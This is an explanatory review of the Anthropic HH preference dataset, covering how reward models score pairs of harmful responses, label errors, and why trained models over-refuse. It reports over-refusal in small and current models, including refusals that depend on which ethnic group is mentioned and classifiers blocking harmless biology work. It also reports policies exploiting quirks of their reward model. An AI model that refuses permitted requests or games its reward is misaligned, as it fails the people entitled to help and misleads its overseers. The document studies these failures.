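This mix of data is plausible. In the audit of the HH dataset, failed replies far outnumbered acceptable ones among the chosen responses. The helpfulness pairs should help by pushing v up, since a coherent recipe nearly always beats a garbled one. But they don't settle the matter completely, because the network also takes the prompt as input. It could fit both parts of the dataset by learning to reward coherence in a conversation about cooking and penalise it in one about theft.

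### When scores meet a threshold

The missing zero point also matters when developers use a score for anything other than subtracting it from another score for the same prompt. Suppose they build a filter that blocks every response with a score below zero. With B at 1 and C at −1, it blocks the plan and lets the vague tips through. If both scores were three points higher, it would let both responses through, and if both were three points lower, it would block both. All three pairs of scores have the same loss, so the training data give no reason to prefer one of these results over another. A training rule that requires the policy to keep its harmlessness score above zero has the same problem. The cost models of some later datasets get their zero point from separate labels.

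Some training methods multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, which also causes trouble. If two equally helpful responses have safety scores of 3 and 1, the safer one gets three times the combined score of the other. If the safety scores are 103 and 101, it gets only 2 percent more, although the gap is still 2 points.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a public reward model to measure the harmlessness of small models. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained the reward model on several datasets, including HH. Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts is legitimate, since any shift for a given prompt affects both averages equally. Counting the responses that score above zero would not be legitimate, because such a shift could change the count.

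In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several drafts and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The choice doesn't depend on the zero point, but the method has a related weakness, since it always picks a draft even when all of them are harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 99 percent of the time, independently each time, and writes 16 drafts, there is an 85 percent chance that all of them are harmful. Even a perfect reward model can then only pick the least bad one.

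Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every response on offer. Their reward for a response is the logarithm of how often annotators choose it minus the logarithm of how often they reject everything. If annotators who see B and C reject both 90 percent of the time, choose B 9 percent of the time and choose C 1 percent of the time, B gets −2.3 and C gets −4.5. An ordinary comparison would have given the same gap of 2.2, but it would not have shown that both scores are below zero, the score of a response that annotators choose as often as they reject everything.

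Rho and Lee tried this on a film-review sentiment task. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32. More drafts can't make the best one worse, so the increase presumably comes from scoring errors, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a bad one that scores too high. A version that could decline to answer cut these failures by 70 percent. Film reviews are very different from red-teaming, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how much it would improve safety.

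### What can be said for these pairs

Pairs in which both responses are harmful can still be useful. A working plan is more harmful than vague tips, and for a more serious crime that difference could matter most. In every row of the table above, the policy gives the detailed plan less often after training, even where refusals have almost disappeared. Developers care about this difference. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe responses on a four-level scale that combines the severity and likelihood of harm, and counts milder remaining failures as progress.

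Mixed pairs can also supply the comparison with harmless responses that both-harmful pairs lack. If a mixed pair puts harmless response A three points above harmful response B, and a both-harmful pair puts B two points above C, then A leads C by five points. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A to C 99.3 percent of the time, although nobody compared the two. The pairs only need to be linked, either on the same prompt or through features that prompts share.

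Comparisons across prompts would make such links directly. For example, an annotator could compare a refusal to help with burglary with vague tips on shoplifting. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for cross-prompt comparisons because the two items tend to differ more, which makes the annotator's job easier. These comparisons would also put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, though the whole scale could still be shifted by an arbitrary constant.

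How far the links can be trusted depends on whether people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if they don't, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the data compare. Suppose workers prefer A to B and B to C, but misclick 5 percent of the time, however obvious the choice. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 95 percent of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates exactly, because a 95 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 2.94 points, and two such leads would make A almost certain to beat C. A reward model trained only on the A–B and B–C pairs puts A 2.94 points above B. Adding an equal number of A–C pairs lowers that lead to 2.31, even though workers still choose A over B 95 percent of the time. Collecting more data with the same mix of pairs would not remove this difference.

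### What reward models trained on the HH dataset learned

The best evidence that the extrapolation works comes from Anthropic's own tests. Bai and colleagues ran their reward models on the first chatbot response from each conversation in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside set of a few thousand conversations whose responses are labeled harmful or not harmful. The harmful responses scored significantly lower. The training loss never compares responses from different conversations, so it doesn't guarantee this result. The models must have learned something about harm that applies across prompts. However, the test compares two distributions of scores, which doesn't show how many mistakes a filter with a fixed cutoff would make.

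The reward models also did well on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had put together earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They chose the better response 86 percent of the time, while people averaged 75 percent. In the three cases where they were confidently wrong, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one sounded knowledgeable but was misleading. The models misjudged honesty in these cases, which is a different error from extrapolating badly about crime.

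Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, or whether workers preferred the higher-scoring response as often as the gap in scores predicted. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident, as workers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. The result doesn't link this under-confidence to pairs in which both responses were harmful.

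Calibration of this sort concerns the gap between two scores, so a reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no meaningful zero. The test pairs also came from the same collection as the training pairs. If about 44 percent of the red-teaming pairs in a test set contain two harmful responses, a good part of the result reflects how well the model ranks one harmful response against another, and the scores of good refusals are tested much less.

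Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), working outside Anthropic, examined in *SEAL* which features a reward model learns from this data. They studied two public reward models from OpenAssistant, one from before training on the HH dataset and one from after. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* used the later one for evaluation. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and whether the response was a refusal, and then estimated how many points each feature added to or subtracted from a response's score.

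Despite its flaws, the HH dataset taught a reward model to favour harmlessness. Before training on the dataset, the model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher, which corresponds to an 89 percent predicted chance of that response being preferred. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The model also rewarded refusals more and penalised sexual content and breaches of privacy more.

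The 2.09-point estimate allows each pair its own baseline, so it directly reflects only the mixed pairs, in which one response is labeled harmless and the other harmful. It shows that the reward model learned to score the harmless response higher when one was available for comparison, but it provides little evidence about how the model scores refusals to prompts that came only with harmful answers.

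The public model's scores also show that treating zero as the border of acceptability can be misleading. Revel and colleagues report that both responses score below zero in 53 percent of the pairs and both score above it in 28 percent. If zero were the border, more than half of the chosen responses would be unacceptable, even though most of the pairs come from ordinary requests for help. The two responses fall on the same side of zero in about four fifths of the pairs, which is understandable because they share the whole conversation up to the last message.

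Annotators' choices can also reflect tone. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds recurring features in preference data without a predefined list. They found that the annotators of the HH dataset disliked informality and jokes, while Reddit users liked them. If the more harmful of two responses was also the more flippant, a reward model could learn that dislike just as easily as it could learn which response was more harmful.

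### Wrong and ambiguous labels

So far the worker's choice has been right, but many labels in the dataset look doubtful. The later OpenAssistant model disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of the pairs. In 8 percent, it disagreed even though its predecessor, which had not been trained on the dataset, had agreed. Revel and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choices in 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had always agreed with the human, but in only 34 percent of those where it persistently disagreed. Some of the disagreements may well be due to human mistakes.

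GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored neither response in 73 percent of the pairs. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the responses in many pairs are hard to tell apart, and their own reading of examples supports that. But each label was only a yes or no, so vague tips and a detailed plan would both be labeled not harmless. The pair would look like a tie on harmlessness even though the plan is clearly worse.

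In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative in about 25 percent of the pairs, meaning that the models on average favored the rejected response despite having trained on the opposite label. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the models. On held-out data, it agreed with the original label in only 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 54.4 percent where the average was near zero and 95.6 percent of the 500 with the highest.

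They then trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did no better than chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest tenths turned them into useful training data. The highest tenth didn't produce the best model, because a model trained on it alone learned surface patterns.

One of the strongest preferences that Wang and colleagues print comes from a mixed pair. Someone asks for a singer's home address, and the response that refuses scores 9.16 points higher than the one that supplies it. But Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the size of the score gap and didn't record harm, so their experiment doesn't show that mixed pairs are generally clear and both-harmful pairs ambiguous. A both-harmful pair such as B against C might be very clear, though two equally vague sets of tips would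 make an ambiguous one.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also sorted HH pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83 percent of the time in the fifth with the largest. This sorting, too, did not account for how harmful the responses were.

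### Newer tests of safety comparisons

Tests of reward models usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises this measure for treating all errors alike, and notes that it is often a poor predictor of a language model's performance after RLHF. For example, one reward model ranks the shoplifting responses A, C, B and another ranks them B, A, C. Both get two of the three comparisons right, but the first will train a policy to refuse and the second will train it to give vague tips.

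Many safety benchmarks focus on the choice between refusing and complying. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes the safety part of a common one, RewardBench. In 200 of the pairs, a refusal should score higher than a dangerous or offensive response. In another 250, the question is harmless but contains alarming words, and an answer should score higher than a refusal. These pairs are useful for testing whether A gets a sensible score, but a reward model could do well on them without being able to tell B from C. Good results are also not robust. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs and found weaknesses in nearly all of them on the safety parts of two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

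Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested how well models rank responses by severity, using pairs from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF data. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which were trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, picked the safer response in only 59 percent of pairs. A general-purpose Llama model did so in 64 percent, and the new reward model in 76 percent. Part of the new model's advantage comes from training on the same kind of pairs, but leaving out an extra set of training examples ordered by severity also lowered its accuracy from 77 to 66 percent.

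The safety classifiers have the opposite problem to the one that opened this section. They separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but their outputs tend to cluster near the extremes, so they give little indication of which of two unsafe responses is worse. This is the strongest evidence for using comparisons between harmful responses, since safe and unsafe labels alone evidently don't teach severity well. However, the test didn't separate pairs of harmful responses from pairs with one harmful and one safe response, so we can't tell from it how much each kind contributed.

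No published experiment appears to vary only the share of both-harmful pairs. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues varied the size of the score gap, and Jiang and colleagues added or removed examples of severity. A direct test would keep the prompts, the number of pairs and the rate of labelling errors fixed while replacing mixed pairs with both-harmful ones in steps. It would then measure how each reward model ranks a good refusal against vague tips on prompts for which its training data contained no refusal.

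## Why do models trained on this data refuse too much?

Bai and colleagues found that many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. This made the models much less useful, and later models still did it to some extent. A reward model that has mostly compared harmful responses could have the opposite fault and score refusals too low.

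Researchers use the term over-refusal for when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a shop owner might ask how thieves usually get goods past the till. The question resembles a request for help with shoplifting, but answering it would help prevent theft, and refusing it doesn't make the model safer.

### One reply for every sensitive prompt

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these policies too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. At intervals during training, they had a policy answer prompts it had not trained on, scored the answers with the reward model, and compared the scores with those of the responses in the preference data. The policy's scores reached the top of the data's range on red-teaming prompts but stayed well within it on helpfulness prompts, so the policy probably still had room to improve in helpfulness.

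A reward model's highest scores are suspect because its training data contains few responses that good. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first reward model. The two reward models agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave the policies higher scores than the second did, a sign that the policies were exploiting quirks of the reward model they trained against. Anthropic's later rounds of data collection added high-scoring responses to the helpfulness data, but such responses remained scarce in the harmlessness data.

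A good harmlessness score is also easy to get. The policy only has to recognise that the shoplifting request is harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that", and the same reply works for requests about burglary and forged prescriptions. Helpful answers have to be different for every question, so they take much longer to learn.

More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a flat refusal is hard to improve on if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Response A is a mild example, since it mentions the likely charge and suggests where to find free food. To learn to prefer A to a flat refusal, a reward model needs pairs in which A is preferred.

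Such pairs were scarce because the conversations continued from the worse response. Even the few chosen responses that the outside audit judged acceptable include flat refusals as well as explanations.

Reversing the direction of the conversations would not be enough. Workers would also have to choose the best response overall, as Bai and colleagues planned, so that they could prefer a more useful response to a flat refusal. Response A is more useful than "I can't answer that", but it isn't obviously less harmful, so a worker who judges only harm has no reason to prefer it.

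In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. A small calculation shows how this can help, and why it isn't a full solution. Suppose a policy can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so it has to treat both alike. Refusing scores three points more than answering on the harmful requests and one point less on the harmless ones. If a share q of the prompts is harmful, refusing has the higher average score when

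3q > 1 − q

or when q is above 25 percent. With equal numbers of both, the policy learns to refuse everything. With nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, it learns to answer everything, including the request for a shoplifting plan. The mixture of prompts determines which mistake the policy makes. To avoid both mistakes, it has to learn the difference.

Anthropic's helpfulness prompts were poorly suited to teaching that difference. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the HH dataset by topic, they found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the red-teaming part. The only topic both parts shared was the general vocabulary of talking to an assistant. A policy could therefore do well on both parts by refusing any question on a topic that red-teamers often raised. Such a policy would wrongly refuse the shop owner's question.

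### A reward model that picks evasive drafts

Models not trained by RLHF also gave evasive answers. Ganguli and colleagues built rejection-sampling models, in which a prompted language model wrote 16 drafts of each reply, a reward model ranked them, and the red-teamer saw the two least harmful. These models were the hardest to provoke into harmful replies at every size tested, but the researchers had the impression that the models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

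The model that wrote the drafts had not been trained on red-teaming data, so the evasive replies must have been among its ordinary drafts, and the reward model must have ranked them near the top. Choosing two drafts out of 16 is also fairly weak optimisation. By an approximation that Bai and colleagues cite, it shifts the output by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about log(16/2), or 2.1, while their RLHF runs could go far beyond that. The reward model therefore favours evasive replies even when optimisation is weak, and stronger optimisation presumably makes the problem worse.

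The evidence is thin, since Ganguli and colleagues don't count evasive replies, and their remark about evasiveness concerns only the rejection-sampling models. The largest RLHF model had about the same harmlessness score but may have reached it differently. In one conversation in the paper, an RLHF model helps for a while, with invented information, before it refuses.

Ganguli and colleagues knew that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so they also trained the reward model on helpfulness comparisons. The reward model still ranked evasive drafts highest.

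### What three small models learned

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the red-teaming data more directly. They chose three small, older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) because these had no extensive safety training, so any refusals should come from the HH dataset. Using the imitation and DPO stages described earlier, they trained three versions of each model: one on only the helpfulness part of the dataset, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered version.

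Chehbouni and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, a set of prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and a set of unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A good model answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones, so a model that refuses everything does no better overall than one that refuses nothing. Chehbouni and colleagues generated 25 responses to each prompt and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry".

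| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
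| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Without the red-teaming data, the models refused almost nothing, however harmful the request. With it, they refused between 44 and 63 percent of the unsafe prompts and between 16 and 34 percent of the safe ones. The models did learn something about harm, because they refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones. But for every 10 percentage points that GPT-2's refusal rate rose on unsafe prompts, it also rose about 5.5 points on safe ones. GPT-2 still failed to refuse nearly two fifths of the unsafe prompts, so its excess caution didn't make it reliably safe.

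Many of these "refusals" were probably apologies for not understanding the prompt. After training on the full dataset, the models more often gave replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's outputs, compared with 0.1 percent after training on helpfulness data alone. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from failed replies, which the audit found to be very common among the chosen responses. The imitation stage would teach this habit even before DPO began.

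A search for "I'm sorry" can't distinguish such a reply from a real refusal. Both are equally useless to the shop owner, so the count of unhelpful replies to safe prompts is still informative. The difference matters more for unsafe prompts. Replying "I don't understand" to a request for a burglary plan does no harm, but the model may not have recognised the request as harmful, and clearer wording might get it to produce the plan. The 61 percent therefore probably overstates how much GPT-2 learned about when to refuse. Phrase matching can also miss a refusal in unusual words or count as a refusal an apology that introduces a full answer.

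The size and age of the models also limit these results. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled a mixture of helpful and harmless data better, so a larger policy might also be better at separating the two kinds of prompt. The results are good evidence that the red-teaming data causes over-refusal in small models that start with no safety training, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would over-refuse.

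### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

Over-refusal does more damage when it mainly affects certain groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues rewrote each of the 50 XSTest prompts related to discrimination with 50 different identity terms, producing 2,500 prompts. Since every term appears in the same 50 sentences, differences in refusal between terms can't come from the rest of the wording.

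GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused only 30 percent of those with the word "young" and 20 percent of those with "older."

Models trained on this data probably refuse too much because identity terms are unevenly distributed across the dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, appear more often in the red-teaming part, where people try to provoke slurs and stereotypes, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in ordinary requests for help. A model can reduce its training loss by associating words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" with refusals, even though the words are harmless.

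To test this explanation, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every sample whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and trained the models again. If the association came from those samples, refusals of safe prompts should fall. The refusal rate fell from 33.74 to 23.18 percent for GPT-2 and from 25.95 to 21.41 percent for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.00 to 17.17 percent. On the rewritten prompts, training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for almost all of the identity terms.

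This supports the explanation, but filtering also made the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. GPT-2's odds of refusing fell by about 40 percent on both safe and unsafe prompts. Across XSTest as a whole, it seems to have become less likely to refuse in general, rather than better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Pythia became worse at telling them apart, refusing more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones. Part of the change may come from having less red-teaming data. Removing the same number of red-teaming and helpfulness samples at random would show how large that part is.

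Chehbouni and colleagues did not propose the filtered dataset as an improvement. Removing every mention of a group also removes the examples a model needs to learn to distinguish a harmless question about Muslim holidays from a harmful request for an anti-Muslim joke. Adding harmless prompts about the same groups, each with a good answer, is the more promising approach.

### Why clean refusals still spill over

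Two papers from 2026 suggest that bad labels and failed replies don't fully explain the over-refusal, which would persist even if every response in the data were correct.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, took 1,000 red-teaming prompts from the HH dataset, discarded the original responses and had GPT-4o write safe refusals. They mixed these with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and trained three newer models to imitate the responses. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, handled more than 90 percent of harmful requests safely, but all three also refused 21 to 34 percent of the safe XSTest prompts.

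That range is close to the 16 to 34 percent in the audit. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differ, but the models trained on clean refusals were much safer and still over-refused about as often. This suggests that the poor responses in the HH dataset explain more of the audit models' unsafe behavior than of their over-refusal.

The explanation that Lu and colleagues give is about how one training step affects other prompts. Write g(x) for the gradient of the log-probability of refusing prompt x, that is, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that refusal more likely. After a small step of size η in that direction, the log-probability of the same refusal on another prompt x′ changes by about

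η × g(x′) · g(x)

When the two gradients point the same way, their dot product is large, and training the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′.

Lu and colleagues measured a version of this product for the first word-piece of the response, which largely determines whether a refusal follows. They used 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only seemed toxic and 25 ordinary ones. The product between the toxic and the seemingly toxic prompts was high throughout training. For example, as training made the models more likely to refuse a question about "terminating people I don't like", it also made them more likely to refuse a similarly worded question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10 percent for a time, although this did not show in the models' normal answers.

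The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that seem toxic, paired with good answers, to the training data. Lu and colleagues tried this with prompts from XSTest. They also tried adding a separate stage before safety training that taught the model to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently internally. OR-Bench, a set of over 1,300 machine-written prompts that look harmful but aren't, gives a fairer comparison than XSTest because neither remedy used its prompts.

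| Model | Safety training only | With answered lookalikes | With separate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

The figures show the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts each model refused. Adding answered lookalikes reduced these refusals in only one of the three models, while the separate stage reduced them in all three. Safety on harmful requests changed by at most two points for the two larger models and improved for the smallest. General knowledge fell modestly, which Lu and colleagues had expected because the separate stage does nothing to preserve it.

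Why do correct answers to the lookalikes not simply cancel the spillover? Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at the competition between the two possible responses. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the correct answer. If ḡ is the average loss gradient from the harmful prompts, one training step on those prompts changes m by about

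η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ

Here g_refuse is the loss gradient for refusing the harmless prompt, and g_answer is the loss gradient for answering it. The margin m grows whenever training on harmful prompts moves the model more towards refusing the harmless prompt than towards answering it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

One explanation for over-refusal is that nearly all harmful prompts call for similar responses, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Harmless prompts that look harmful need answers that have little in common, such as how to stop a Python process and how to help a shop owner, so their gradients are spread over many directions. This could explain why Bai and colleagues observed that refusing is easier to learn than helping.

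Chen and colleagues tested the idea by removing, from the updates for harmless lookalikes, the part that lay along the main directions of the refusal gradients. Ordinary training that included answered lookalikes raised the share of difficult OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 26 to 66 percent. Removing the shared directions raised it to 72 percent, and also training the model, in the same updates, to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart raised it to 77 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the answered lookalikes. The simple remedy looks more effective here than in the results of Lu and colleagues, but the test was easier because Chen and colleagues trained on other prompts from the same benchmark.

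In both papers, the models learned to imitate a single correct response, without preference pairs. The same reasoning should apply to DPO, since each step raises the probability of the chosen response through the same kind of gradient. If the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a shoplifting plan, the step makes refusing more likely and complying less likely, and both changes can affect how the model responds to the shop owner's question. A pair of two harmful responses has no such direct effect, because neither is a refusal. It contributes to over-refusal indirectly, by taking the place of a pair that could have taught the model to prefer a thoughtful refusal to a flat one, or an answer to a needless refusal.

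### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Leading models now refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate of 0.06 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.41 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates haven't fallen steadily. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier release, gives 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic has changed its test categories since then, so small differences between releases may be due to changes in the questions as much as changes in the models.

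All these rates are below 1 percent, compared with 16 to 34 percent for the small models in the audit, but the tests are different. People wrote the XSTest prompts to provoke mistaken refusals, and a model can do very well on a broader set of harmless questions while still failing on many of those prompts. It is also unclear from the rates whether over-refusal fell because of better preference data, larger models or something else in training.

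A model that rarely refuses harmless general questions can still often refuse harmless questions in particular fields. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless requests. This is the same pattern as in GPT-2 and OPT, in a much more capable model and a narrower field.

Some of the caution has moved out of the policy and into separate classifiers that check for risky topics. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable model answers certain queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and says they trigger in under 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers found higher rates in technical work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that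 the weaker model handled about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly in science, and Vals AI reported refusal rates of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions.

A model's own over-refusal rate can therefore be close to zero while a biologist using the product still can't get an answer. The trade-off is easier to adjust when a classifier does the blocking, since developers can change its threshold without retraining the policy. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms compared with Fable 5 at launch, but kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless work.

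## Is the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the goals or in the data?

Many papers treat over-refusal as an unavoidable result of making a model safer. On this view, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so a model can become more harmless only by becoming less helpful. Another possibility is that the two goals are mostly compatible and the conflict comes from the training data. Better data would then prevent much of the over-refusal.

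### Mixing the two kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues measured the trade-off by training reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the share of helpfulness comparisons ranged from 0 to 100 percent in 10-point steps. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, the most available from the red-teaming data, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results.

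Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right 50 percent of the time. A model that is right only 30 percent of the time has learned something relevant but applies it backwards, since reversing its choices would make it right 70 percent of the time.

The labels probably reward engagement with the request in the helpfulness set and penalise it in the red-teaming set. When someone asks for a soup recipe, workers prefer the full recipe to a vague reply. When someone asks how to shoplift, the labels favour the vague tips (B) over the detailed plan (C). Suppose the more forthcoming response wins in 80 percent of helpfulness pairs and 20 percent of red-teaming pairs. A reward model that ignores the prompt has to use one rule for both. If it favours forthcoming responses, it gets 80 percent of the helpfulness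 pairs right and 20 percent of the red-teaming pairs. If it favours less forthcoming ones, those figures are reversed. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can get 80 percent on both.

Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models do something like identify the kind of conversation first and then score it accordingly. Larger models seem to be better at this. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the training mixture contained some of each kind and then stayed almost flat, while the accuracy of smaller models peaked distinctly at mixtures near the middle. A few thousand comparisons of the missing kind were apparently enough to give a large model most of the gain.

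The researchers also tried changing the weight λ on the red-teaming data instead of the amount:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and by only 1.5 percent in the largest.

Large reward models trained on both the HH data and comparisons of article summaries did as well on each as models trained on that dataset alone. So reward models can learn two things at once, and the clash has something to do with helpfulness and harmlessness in particular.

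### Two explanations for the same numbers

The argument that the conflict is in the goals is that a complete and accurate plan is the most helpful answer to someone who wants to rob a shop, and also the most harmful. Collecting data more carefully cannot change that. Bai and colleagues therefore say that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness.

The mixing experiments don't test this case, because no worker judged the same pair for both qualities. Workers judged the recipe for helpfulness and the shoplifting plan for harm. Both judgments are consistent with a single aim, to be as useful as possible without helping anyone do harm. Large models also did well on both sets at once, and they couldn't have done so if the labels often contradicted each other on similar prompts.

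Below-chance accuracy therefore means that a rule learned from one set of prompts fails on the other. This may be because the goals differ, because neither set contains the prompts that would teach the model where the rule stops applying, or because the red-teaming workers so often had to choose between a harmful response and a broken one.

Chehbouni and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to vague goals and poor data. They surveyed the 100 papers citing Bai and colleagues' work that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, and looked for terms such as "trade-off", "tax" and "competing objectives". Half of the papers mentioned the trade-off as a cost of safety, although Bai and colleagues had raised it as a possible limitation of their dataset. Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference training or cited it as background, so their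 authors had little reason to ask where the trade-off came from.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness can contradict each other, for example when someone asks for instructions for killing a person. They object to using that contradiction to excuse unrelated failures, such as refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group. They also think developers create much of the apparent conflict by leaving ethics until the last stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text from the internet.

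The objection is a good one, but the survey only records how researchers talk about the trade-off, and a common belief may still be true. The audit's training experiments don't settle the question either, because none of them used better examples. Lu and colleagues' models did learn from clean refusals but still over-refused.

### Requests on which the goals agree

Requests that involve no danger can help separate the two explanations. If someone asks for help with a wedding speech, a good draft and a poor one are equally harmless. A reward model that had learned only to avoid harm would therefore pick the good draft about half the time. Picking it far less often would mean the model had also learned something else.

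*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports tests of this kind. They trained 54 small reward models on the HH dataset, one for each combination of six base models, three random seeds and three choices of data (the helpfulness part, the red-teaming part, or both). The table gives the average share of test pairs in which the better response got the higher score. The ordinary instructions come from the easy part of the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the other prompts come from XSTest.

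| Training data | Ordinary instructions | Safe prompts that look dangerous | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming only | 18% | 6% | 99% |
| Helpfulness only | 87% | 91% | 12% |
| Both | 88% | 64% | 86% |

The conflict between the goals can explain the 12 percent in the second row, because someone who cares only about helpfulness will prefer an answer to a refusal even when the question is dangerous. But it can't explain the 18 percent in the first row, where models trained on red-teaming data picked the worse answer to ordinary instructions more than four times out of five. The result was almost the same on a harder set of instructions. These models seem to have learned to give good answers lower scores in general, perhaps because so many of the chosen responses in their training data were vague or had failed.

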